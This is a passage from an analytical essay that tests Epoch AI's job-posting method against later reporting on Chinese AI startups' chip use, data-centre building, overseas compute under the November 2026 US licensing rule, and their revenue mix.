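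DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a rare inside account of these trade-offs during the company's first funding round, when he privately answered investors' questions for about four hours. A transcript later leaked. Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek had paused its next round and that Liang was frustrated about the leak, which suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

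This ratio of four to one is in the middle of Cunningham's range for inference, but it overstates the value of Huawei's chips for training. The training ratio is eight to ten to one, so the same 16,000 chips would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. Liang was probably thinking of inference. Cunningham calculates that the 16,000 chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, or 3 to 5 trillion if they ran only V4-Pro. DeepSeek's paying customers were using perhaps 3 to 10 trillion a day. Huawei chips could therefore plausibly handle most or all of that traffic, although this estimate of capacity doesn't show how DeepSeek uses them.

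Wu and colleagues' exception for post-training also makes sense, because most of the time in reinforcement learning is spent on inference, as the model attempts tasks over and over.

Even for inference, there are not enough domestic chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined capacity of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's production for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is less than 4% of that. These figures cover worldwide production, and Chinese companies can get only a small part of Nvidia's. The figures still help explain why a firm as large as ByteDance would hire specialists for both kinds of chip.

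### By December 2026

After the July conference, Triolo predicted that Moonshot and Alibaba would gradually move their work to domestic chips, starting with inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They would move their main pre-training only once Huawei's new systems had proved reliable or relying on Nvidia had become too risky. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended, reported that Chinese companies still largely trained their leading models on Blackwell-class chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Moonshot had allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

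Relying on Nvidia became riskier in November, when the US began to require licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Alibaba also announced a change that bears directly on Epoch's guess. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts on 19 November that the Qwen team was training its next generation of models on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip business, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

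The statement probably doesn't apply to Qwen4 Max, which Alibaba had released three days earlier. "Next generation" presumably means Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters that Alibaba announced in September, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. T-Head's most powerful chip, the V900, will not enter mass production until early 2027, so the team must be using the M890, which came out in May, or an older chip. Wu did not say whether the work included pre-training or whether Alibaba was also using Nvidia chips.

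Wu was more definite about inference. Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's service for offering models to customers, already runs models on domestic chips, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026), a report on the same call. In September Wu had said that a system built from M890 chips was handling inference for models with more than 2 trillion parameters. This supports the first half of Epoch's guess better than anything in the postings does. T-Head had shipped 560,000 AI chips in total by November, so Alibaba's use of them could be substantial. Alibaba also has a reason to publicise this use, since it is preparing to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

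There is less evidence about DeepSeek. In late November, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, mentioned that DeepSeek was "reportedly" training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, but gave no source or number of chips. After the confusion over V4, it would be sensible to wait for a technical paper before accepting this. In December, the press described MiniMax's M4 as built for Huawei chips, but it may not have been trained on them, because a company can design a model to run on one kind of chip and train it on another.

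The report about DeepSeek is at least plausible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster worked. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. The final run may account for only a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller versions. Cunningham therefore thinks a company would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips for much of a year, several times the 16,000 that Liang described to investors.

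## Where the computing power comes from

A cluster of 50,000 chips needs a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. Wu and colleagues concluded that the Chinese startups set up their own data centres and also rent from domestic cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

Epoch AI's evidence came from three of the four startups. Moonshot advertised for someone to buy cloud computing and for someone to procure data centres. In another posting, it sought help combining "public cloud and self-built intelligent computing centers". MiniMax sought top science and engineering talent to work on, among other things, its own data centres. DeepSeek had a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, in northern China.

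The meaning of "self-built" is unclear here. A company can rent chips from a cloud provider that owns everything, buy chips and put them in a leased hall, or buy chips and put up the building too, with its own power supply and cooling. A company that only leases the hall might still call the result its own data centre. Moonshot's posting about procuring data centres fits leasing at least as well as construction. MiniMax's wording is also weak evidence, because data centres came fourth on its list, in the same line as keeping software systems reliable.

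The evidence for renting is clearer, but the word "domestic" doesn't come from the postings. Wu and colleagues' description doesn't show whether Moonshot's buyer of cloud capacity was dealing with a Chinese provider such as Alibaba or with a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia.

### DeepSeek's project in Ulanqab

DeepSeek is the best test of this kind of reasoning, because outsiders drew a conclusion from its postings months before anyone who knew about the project talked to the press. In April 2026, shortly before releasing V4, DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. Two of the roles were senior delivery manager and senior operations and maintenance engineer, according to 陳, in *中美搶攻AI算力高地*. The new staff would work on a data centre from the start of the project through construction to daily operation. CnTechPost's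 *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* inferred that DeepSeek would build one and no longer rely only on clever software.

DeepSeek's posting for a delivery manager is better evidence that it is getting a new data centre than its posting for an operations engineer. Delivery managers oversee the handover of new facilities, so a company has little use for one unless somebody is building it a data centre. An operations engineer could look after servers in a leased hall. Ulanqab has plenty of potential landlords, and DeepSeek may already have leased space somewhere in the region. US officials believe that it used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Inner Mongolia data centre, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Wu and colleagues reproduced the operations posting in June, but the delivery manager posting would have made their case stronger.

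On 13 June, eleven days before Epoch published, Liang (2026) noted in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* that DeepSeek also wanted engineers to design and plan data centres. This is harder to explain if DeepSeek only meant to rent finished ones. Journalists had therefore reached Epoch's conclusion about DeepSeek first, but they had also relied on job postings.

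Bloomberg reported on 30 July that DeepSeek wanted to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, citing people familiar with the plan. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, part of the capacity would be in a new facility of DeepSeek's own and part in space leased from other companies. DeepSeek was pushing to have at least some of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear which chips it would use, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

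Bloomberg also pointed to a DeepSeek posting for data-centre staff, possibly in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia. In it, the company told applicants they would help build a gigawatt-scale campus. Wu and colleagues don't mention the posting, so DeepSeek may have published it after their snapshot.

In August DeepSeek advertised for a data-centre team in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. It wanted electrical and civil engineers, heating and ventilation specialists, and other staff, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026). The work covered planning, construction, testing and operations, at sites ranging from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses. The postings are useful confirmation from the company itself, since Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, though they came too late to predict anything.

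A second Bloomberg report, in September, gave details about the chips. According to TechNode, DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no current plans to train on them. That number is ten times the allocation of Huawei chips that Liang Wenfeng had described to investors.

The postings therefore revealed the location, and DeepSeek's involvement from construction onwards, more than three months before Bloomberg did. They also revealed the approximate size, though perhaps only a few weeks early. They did not show that DeepSeek would lease part of the capacity, when it would start using it, or which chips it would buy. People interested in export controls would most like to know about the chips.

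### What DeepSeek has built so far

Almost everything known about the Ulanqab project concerns plans. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, an account of the September report, described the data centre as under construction. There is no sign that any of it is running yet, and DeepSeek reportedly didn't schedule any of it to be running by now.

The schedule is believable, based on the progress of a nearby campus in Ulanqab. Epoch has used satellite images to follow the construction of this large site, which belongs to the Chinese data-centre operator VNET. VNET started clearing the land in March 2024 and had the first building operating by July 2025. By December, the campus had four working buildings and 221 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and speculates that ByteDance is the user. Later buildings are taking about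 two years each. If DeepSeek broke ground in the middle of 2026, it could reasonably expect its first hall by late 2027. A full gigawatt would take longer.

Money is a bigger obstacle than construction. Epoch estimates that VNET's campus cost $8.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost around $38 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated $50 billion for a gigawatt equipped with the most advanced chips. DeepSeek's first funding round raised about $7.4 billion, enough for roughly 200 megawatts at VNET's price if it had spent the money on nothing else. This may be why DeepSeek plans to lease some of the space. It was also reportedly in talks to raise billions more for infrastructure.

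The chips may arrive even more slowly than the money. A shortage of components, especially advanced memory, will probably limit Huawei's output of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Huawei has other customers, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. Even the whole order would use only part of the planned gigawatt. If a 950DT has about as much computing power as the average Ascend chip made in 2026, which is roughly 0.6 of an H100, then 160,000 of them come to about 94,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than VNET's campus already has.

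DeepSeek chose Ulanqab, a city about 350 kilometres from Beijing. Its average temperature is around 4°C, which reduces the need for cooling. About 67% of the area's electricity comes from wind and sun, according to figures from the energy company Envision in Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The city is also a hub in a national programme that moves computing from the crowded east of China to regions with more energy. Over a dozen companies are planning data-centre projects there, which is another reason to be careful with job postings. A posting with an Ulanqab address shows that a company wants computing power in the city, but somebody else may own the data centre.

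### The other startups' data centres

Z.ai seems to be the startup furthest along in building its own data centre, but Wu and colleagues gave no example of a data-centre posting from it. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported on 21 July that part of the facility was already in operation, so construction must have been well advanced when Epoch collected the postings four weeks earlier. Z.ai intends to use the facility to train its leading models. It also runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

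The gap may have an innocent explanation. Z.ai may have hired its data-centre staff months earlier, or a contractor may have employed most of them. A snapshot of vacancies is more likely to show a project that is about to start than one that is nearly finished. That could explain why DeepSeek, which had a plan but no staff, was more visible in the postings than Z.ai, which apparently already had the building.

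"Completed" may be too strong. Ten days later, 凤凰网, summarising Bloomberg, described Z.ai's gigawatt project as still in progress and added that a data centre of that size would be far larger than any a Chinese company was operating. Both reports could be right if Z.ai had finished the buildings but filled only a few with chips.

Envision's campus in Ulanqab is a similar case. When it opened on 6 August, Global Times called it completed and gave a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, Envision had built the first 120 megawatts by then and planned to reach 800 by the end of 2027. The customers are two unnamed internet companies. Announcements like these usually give the capacity of the finished campus, and the part already working can be much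 smaller.

MiniMax has built some of its own computing infrastructure, but probably not a data centre building. On 6 December its founder, Yan Junjie, told partners that over the past year the company had built 80% of its AI infrastructure itself, including clusters, storage and "sandboxes", closed environments where models can safely run code. He also ranked MiniMax among China's leading operators of computing assets, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax已成为国内前几的算力资产运营者*. His account only partly confirms the June posting, because a company can assemble clusters in leased halls, and storage and sandboxes are largely software. MiniMax has money to build more. In July it set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion), partly for infrastructure, according to Hsiao (2026), *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*.

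MiniMax is renting more computing power than ever. In August it raised its spending limits with Alibaba Cloud under a three-year agreement, according to TechNode's *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion* (2026).

| Year | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $115 million | $300 million |
| 2027 | $125 million | $400 million |
| 2028 | $135 million | $500 million |
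| Total | $375 million | $1.2 billion |

These are ceilings, so MiniMax may spend less. But the company would hardly need a limit that rises every year if it expected to move most of its work into its own data centres by 2028. MiniMax (2026) also said that its research spending grew from $124 million in the first half of 2025 to $297 million a year later, mainly because of cloud services for training.

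There is plenty of evidence that Moonshot rents computing power and none that it has its own data centre. In July Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba to train and run its Kimi models. Alibaba denied supplying H200s, the chip Bloomberg's sources had named, but did not deny the number, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Alibaba usually expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud. Moonshot also pieced together capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*, which cites The Information.

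In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where the US doesn't allow the chips to be sold. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover 256 chips, a small addition to 20,000.

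Wu and colleagues were right that Moonshot rents a lot of computing power. The self-built part of its "hybrid" approach may be small or years away. It may also have always meant servers that Moonshot owns but keeps in another company's data center.

### Computing power abroad

The postings' largest omission was computing power outside China. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded by renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

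Before the US tightened its rules in November, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese firms would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites the institute as expecting overseas computing power to make up a quarter of China's total at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. If both sets of figures come from the same projection, they also imply how much computing power the institute expected inside China.

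| H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Overseas share of total | one quarter | one third |
| Implied total | 4.0 million | 8.4 million |
| Implied amount inside China | 3.0 million | 5.6 million |

The last two rows are approximate because the shares are rounded. Overseas capacity would have nearly tripled, while capacity inside China would have nearly doubled. Chips rented abroad would have provided about 40% of all the growth, making them a central part of Chinese companies' expansion plans. Counting only the chips in China therefore understates the computing power Chinese companies can use. About 10% of the world's AI computing power has landed in China since 2022, compared with 72% in the US, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, but these figures count chips that a Chinese company rents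 in Malaysia as Malaysian.

The 1,604 postings contain no trace of Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. One likely reason is that renting creates few jobs for the tenant. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia hires the electricians and technicians, and advertises those jobs on its own website. The Chinese customer needs a few people to negotiate contracts, and Moonshot's cloud buyer could have been one of them.

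Engineers write the same code for an Nvidia chip in Malaysia as for one in Beijing, so a posting for engineers with CUDA experience could involve chips in either place. ByteDance's CUDA posting may well have involved chips abroad, at least in part. Bankers were arranging a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve the company, but they paused because of the new US rule.

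Companies also had good reason not to mention renting computing power abroad in job advertisements. The practice was generally legal, but American politicians were openly discussing how to stop it, and some of the arrangements may not have been legal. A person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not make clear whether it rented them or bought them without permission. Moonshot also looked at data centres in Europe, mostly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

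Wu and colleagues pointed out this gap in a note, but readers who remember only their heading about startups "renting domestic cloud compute" will overlook a quarter to a third of the computing power.

### The licensing rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, American rules have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent their computing power to a Chinese company without sending it any chips.

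BIS closed most of this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides or will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to access through a middleman, and to chips already installed if the owner starts using them for such a customer.

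The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of about 750 chips, citing TechCrunch. That is enough for experiments or a modest service but not for pre-training a leading model. Training DeepSeek V4-Pro took an estimated 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months for the same run, or less if part of the work used 8-bit numbers.

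A Chinese company can't easily get around the limit by renting 750 chips in each of several places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which include sites that share resources or balance work between them. The supplier also can't avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are, because BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to provide information about them.

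The rule also requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they report regularly on the chips they receive. The licence requirement could affect Chinese tenants indirectly, by making data centres slower to build in the countries where they have rented much of their computing power.

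BIS will decide on applications case by case rather than impose a complete ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get permission. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people, are exempt. This may help ByteDance and Alibaba, because TikTok and online shops depend on such systems, but it doesn't help startups that only make language models.

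### Which companies the rule exposes

Moonshot appears to be the most exposed of the four startups. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks that it and Alibaba rely more than other developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. Losing all access is the worst case, since some data centres may get licences.

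Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the bank Maybank, expects Chinese companies to compete fiercely for the computing power inside the country. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the weakest competitors because they would have to rent from their rivals, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent invested early in their own data centres. MiniMax's growing agreement with Alibaba Cloud is consistent with this view. Less is known about how much MiniMax rents abroad. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. That would suggest overseas renting or smuggling, but the claim is one person's research and doesn't establish where the chips were.

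Z.ai has a large data centre full of Chinese chips, which should make it safer, but Reuters reported on 26 November that its next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If that source is right, Z.ai still depended on foreign computing power for something important, and its own data centre can't yet fill the gap. The delay may have other causes. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped several Chinese developers, including Z.ai, from training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such measures to slow some Chinese labs sooner than the chip rule does.

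DeepSeek's plan for Ulanqab suits the new situation best because it uses Chinese chips in China, but those chips are for inference. According to Mint, DeepSeek had looked into training on Huawei's processors and was still relying on Nvidia's in September. DeepSeek could therefore suffer too if some of its Nvidia processors are abroad.

Wu and colleagues described two sources of computing power, and the rule makes both more important and harder to get. Renting at home means competing for a limited supply. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is already working at 98% of capacity, and in early November the Chinese government was holding back a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200s because it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. Alibaba also has to divide its computing power between customers and Qwen. Some of its staff were already disappointed that Moonshot's models had beaten Qwen on several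 tests with the help of Alibaba's own cloud. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company might reduce its long-term target for new data centres.

Building a data center has become more attractive for a startup that would otherwise depend on a rival, but the startup also needs chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 chips, costs about $8 million, which Wang says is too much for smaller developers. DeepSeek and other buyers of the newest domestic chips face waits of more than a year. The first part of DeepSeek's capacity in Ulanqab is not due until about ten months after the February deadline.

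## Who the startups sell to

Investors still pay for most of the startups' computing power. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, more than twice its revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). In July it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, over 28 times its first-half revenue. The startups will eventually need customers to cover these costs. Wu and colleagues used the job postings to work out which customers each startup was pursuing.

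### Sales jobs and marketing jobs

Wu and colleagues sorted the go-to-market postings at Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot into two groups, business sales and marketing. They left out DeepSeek, which had only one sales opening, and the Seed and Qwen teams, whose parent companies may do the selling. Most of these postings at Z.ai were for business sales, while most at MiniMax and Moonshot were for marketing. Wu and colleagues compared MiniMax and Moonshot to OpenAI, and Z.ai to Anthropic, which focuses more on business customers.

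This sorting is flawed because "business sales" describes a kind of customer, while "marketing" describes a kind of work. A marketer at MiniMax might advertise a companion app to the public or persuade programmers to build software on MiniMax's models. Programmers usually buy access to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, and can sign up online without speaking to a salesperson. A company could therefore earn most of its money from businesses and still post job ads mainly for marketers.

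On-premise deployment, which means installing a model in a customer's own data centre, is much more work because somebody has to find the customer, negotiate a contract and connect the model to the customer's systems. A company that does a lot of this will need salespeople. The postings are therefore better evidence of how a startup sells than of who its customers are.

### The accounts for 2025

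Wu and colleagues thought the difference in hiring made sense given the companies' sources of revenue. About 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products such as Talkie and Hailuo, and 73.7% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue came from on-premise deployment. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai.

The companies' own accounts support the first three figures. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), consumer products made up 71.4% of revenue in 2024 and 67.2% in 2025, and 73.0% of 2025 revenue came from outside the Chinese mainland. Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under the company's former legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives the same 73.7% for on-premise deployment, down from 84.5% in 2024.

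Each company's main source of revenue was already becoming less dominant in 2025. On-premise work was also becoming less profitable for Z.ai. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 66% to 48.8% because the company had to put more resources into delivery.

The postings match the accounts, which gives some support to the method because the two kinds of evidence are independent. The accounts already showed that Z.ai sold mainly to businesses and MiniMax mainly to consumers, so the postings were more useful for details that the accounts left out.

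### What the postings added

Some of Z.ai's postings named government institutions and state-owned enterprises as target clients, including in energy and finance. Z.ai describes its on-premise customers more generally, as large enterprises and public institutions that care about data security and want models adapted to domestic chips.

Z.ai also advertised for people to expand its business in the US, targeting Fortune Global 500 companies. This is evidence of an ambition that Z.ai's small foreign revenue would not have suggested, but it doesn't show that any of those companies had bought anything. An American company could also download the open GLM models and run them itself instead of paying Z.ai.

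MiniMax had 16 openings in San Francisco, and others in Hong Kong, London, Singapore, Dubai, Berlin, Tokyo, Seoul, Madrid, Mexico City and the Paris region. Wu and colleagues don't specify how many of these were sales jobs. Some of the 16 may well have been for engineers, since the American labs do most of their hiring in San Francisco.

Still, the list of cities is more informative than the revenue table in MiniMax's annual report, which only separates the Chinese mainland from the rest of the world. Dubai and Mexico City stand out because Denain and Hutcheson found in March that Anthropic and OpenAI had no sales openings in the Middle East or Latin America, though they were hiring salespeople across Europe and Asia-Pacific. MiniMax may have seen a chance to sell where its American competitors were paying less attention, but a list of cities is weak evidence of a strategy.

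### The first half of 2026

By the time Epoch collected the postings, both companies' mix of revenue was very different from 2025. At the end of August, the companies published results for the half-year that ended on 30 June, a week after the snapshot. Z.ai's cloud revenue, which comes from customers who use its models over the internet, had risen to 86.5% of its total. MiniMax's revenue from its developer platform and enterprise services had reached 63.4% of its total, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

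Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives the second half, which shows how suddenly the change came.

| Revenue | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, cloud (million yuan) | 29 | 161 | 825 |
| Z.ai, on-premise (million yuan) | 162 | 372 | 129 |
| Z.ai, cloud share | 15% | 30% | 87% |
| MiniMax, consumer products ($ million) | 21 | 32 | 43 |
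| MiniMax, platform and enterprise ($ million) | 9 | 17 | 74 |
| MiniMax, platform and enterprise share | 30% | 34% | 63% |

Most of Z.ai's change came from the growth of its cloud business. On-premise revenue was only about a fifth lower than a year earlier. It fell much further from the second half of 2025, but some of that drop may be seasonal, because the first half of 2025 was also weak. Z.ai attributed the decline to being more selective about on-premise projects and to some of those customers moving to the cloud.

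Programming was the main reason for the growth, and Z.ai reported that coding had become its primary source of revenue. Programmers can pay for each use of a GLM model or subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan. Use of Z.ai's cloud platform grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, even though its average API price roughly doubled. The cloud business had a lower gross margin than on-premise work (24.6% versus 37.9%), but it earned four times as much gross profit because its revenue was much larger.

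MiniMax also moved towards business customers, but the 63.4% probably overstates the shift. The category, "Open Platform and other AI-based enterprise services", includes people who buy access for themselves, since MiniMax attributed its growth partly to "paying individual users" and to its Token Plan. Revenue from consumer products doubled in a year, and their share fell only because the platform grew eightfold. MiniMax still lost $358 million in the half-year on revenue of $117 million.

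Wu and colleagues published two months before these results came out, but there were already strong hints. In March, KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026) reported that MiniMax wanted to become an AI platform company. MiniMax disclosed that its coding subscribers had used more than ten times as many tokens in February as in December. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported more than 242,000 paying developers and a shortage of computing power despite large price increases.

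MiniMax and Z.ai gave their investors similar formulas. MiniMax described the value of an AI platform company as "Intelligence Density x Token Throughput", and Z.ai defined the commercial value of AI as the "Upper Bound of Intelligence" multiplied by the "Token Consumption Scale". Both roughly mean building a better model and getting people to use it more. Wu and colleagues described the startups' commercial strategies as "pretty varied", which was true of their 2025 revenue, but by June the two listed companies were becoming more alike.

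### Why the sales jobs missed the change

Both companies grew this fast while spending less on sales and marketing. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, that spending fell by 15% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. It had exceeded revenue at both companies in the first half of 2025, but a year later it was 19% of revenue at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. MiniMax attributed its decrease to cutting promotion and relying on users to find its products themselves.

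Z.ai put its account of the half-year's sales under the heading "The Right Model Will Natively Go to Market". The heading flatters Z.ai's own product, but a test in August supports it, because developers took up a Z.ai model before the company's salespeople could tell them whose it was. Z.ai released the model anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, on two platforms for developers, OpenRouter and OpenCode. According to Z.ai, developers ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days, and it became the most-used model on both platforms. When Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, it announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

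Counting go-to-market jobs therefore gives too much weight to whatever takes the most people to sell. Z.ai could need most of its salespeople for on-premise deployment, even though on-premise deployment brings in only 13.5% of its revenue. The openings may also have been for a growing part of that business. On-premise sales of general models fell by more than half from a year earlier, but those of enterprise agents quadrupled to 56 million yuan. Z.ai adapts these agents to a company's own data and tools so that they can carry out tasks, and selling them probably takes a lot of work.

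So Z.ai's postings were a poor guide to where its revenue was coming from, though they may still have accurately reflected whom it wanted to hire. MiniMax's marketing jobs are even harder to interpret, because the marketers could have been promoting Talkie or the developer platform.

### Foreign customers

MiniMax became less dependent on foreign customers, even though it posted jobs in San Francisco and ten other cities outside the mainland. Revenue from outside the mainland more than tripled from a year earlier, to $71 million, but mainland revenue grew more than fivefold, to $46 million, so the foreign share fell from 71.8% to 60.8%. The openings may have been meant to support future growth abroad, so it's too early to call them a failure.

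MiniMax's growth at home also conflicts with what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in July. Graylin reported that text models and general assistants earned little inside China, and that foreign demand had become the Chinese labs' main source of growth. Video generation was an exception, because Chinese consumers and businesses pay for it. MiniMax sells video models, so video may explain part of its mainland growth, but its results don't separate video from text.

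It is harder to tell whether Z.ai sold more abroad, because its half-year results split revenue by type of service, not by country. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that its business covered 218 countries and regions, but a handful of users would be enough to count a country. Better evidence comes from OpenRouter, which developers use to reach many companies' models through one interface. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July, OpenRouter's five most-used models all came from Chinese companies, and Z.ai was among the Chinese companies in the top ten.

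Z.ai's foreign share has probably risen above 9.8% as a result. But its Chinese customers were also buying more. Nine of China's ten biggest internet companies were using GLM by early 2026, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. Z.ai clearly moved towards the cloud, but the evidence that it moved towards foreign customers is much weaker. Its results don't show whether the American sales jobs led to any contracts.

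### Moonshot

The postings may be most useful for learning about Moonshot, which is private and doesn't publish accounts. They show that it was hiring mainly marketers, and an earlier posting had revealed its plan to operate in Singapore. They don't show whether the marketers would promote the Kimi chatbot to the public or Kimi's API to developers.

Other evidence suggests that Moonshot sells to developers. It was among the Chinese companies in OpenRouter's top ten in July, and in August Fortune linked growing business interest in open-weight models to the release of Kimi K3. If Graylin is right that general assistants earn little in China, the Kimi chatbot is unlikely to bring in much money from Chinese users, and Moonshot would need to earn most of its revenue from developers, businesses or users abroad. This is a guess based on the market as a whole, and Moonshot could be an exception.

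A model's popularity among developers is an unreliable guide to its maker's revenue. Other companies can host open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi and charge for access, so some of what developers spend on Kimi may never reach Moonshot. Moonshot's valuation doesn't measure its current revenue either, because it mostly reflects what investors expect the company to earn later.

Moonshot's planned listing in Hong Kong should settle the question, because the company will have to publish its revenue. If it follows Z.ai and MiniMax, it will also show how much comes from consumers, businesses and abroad. These figures would test Epoch's conclusion better than Z.ai's and MiniMax's results, because Wu and colleagues had already seen those two companies' 2025 accounts.

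### The comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

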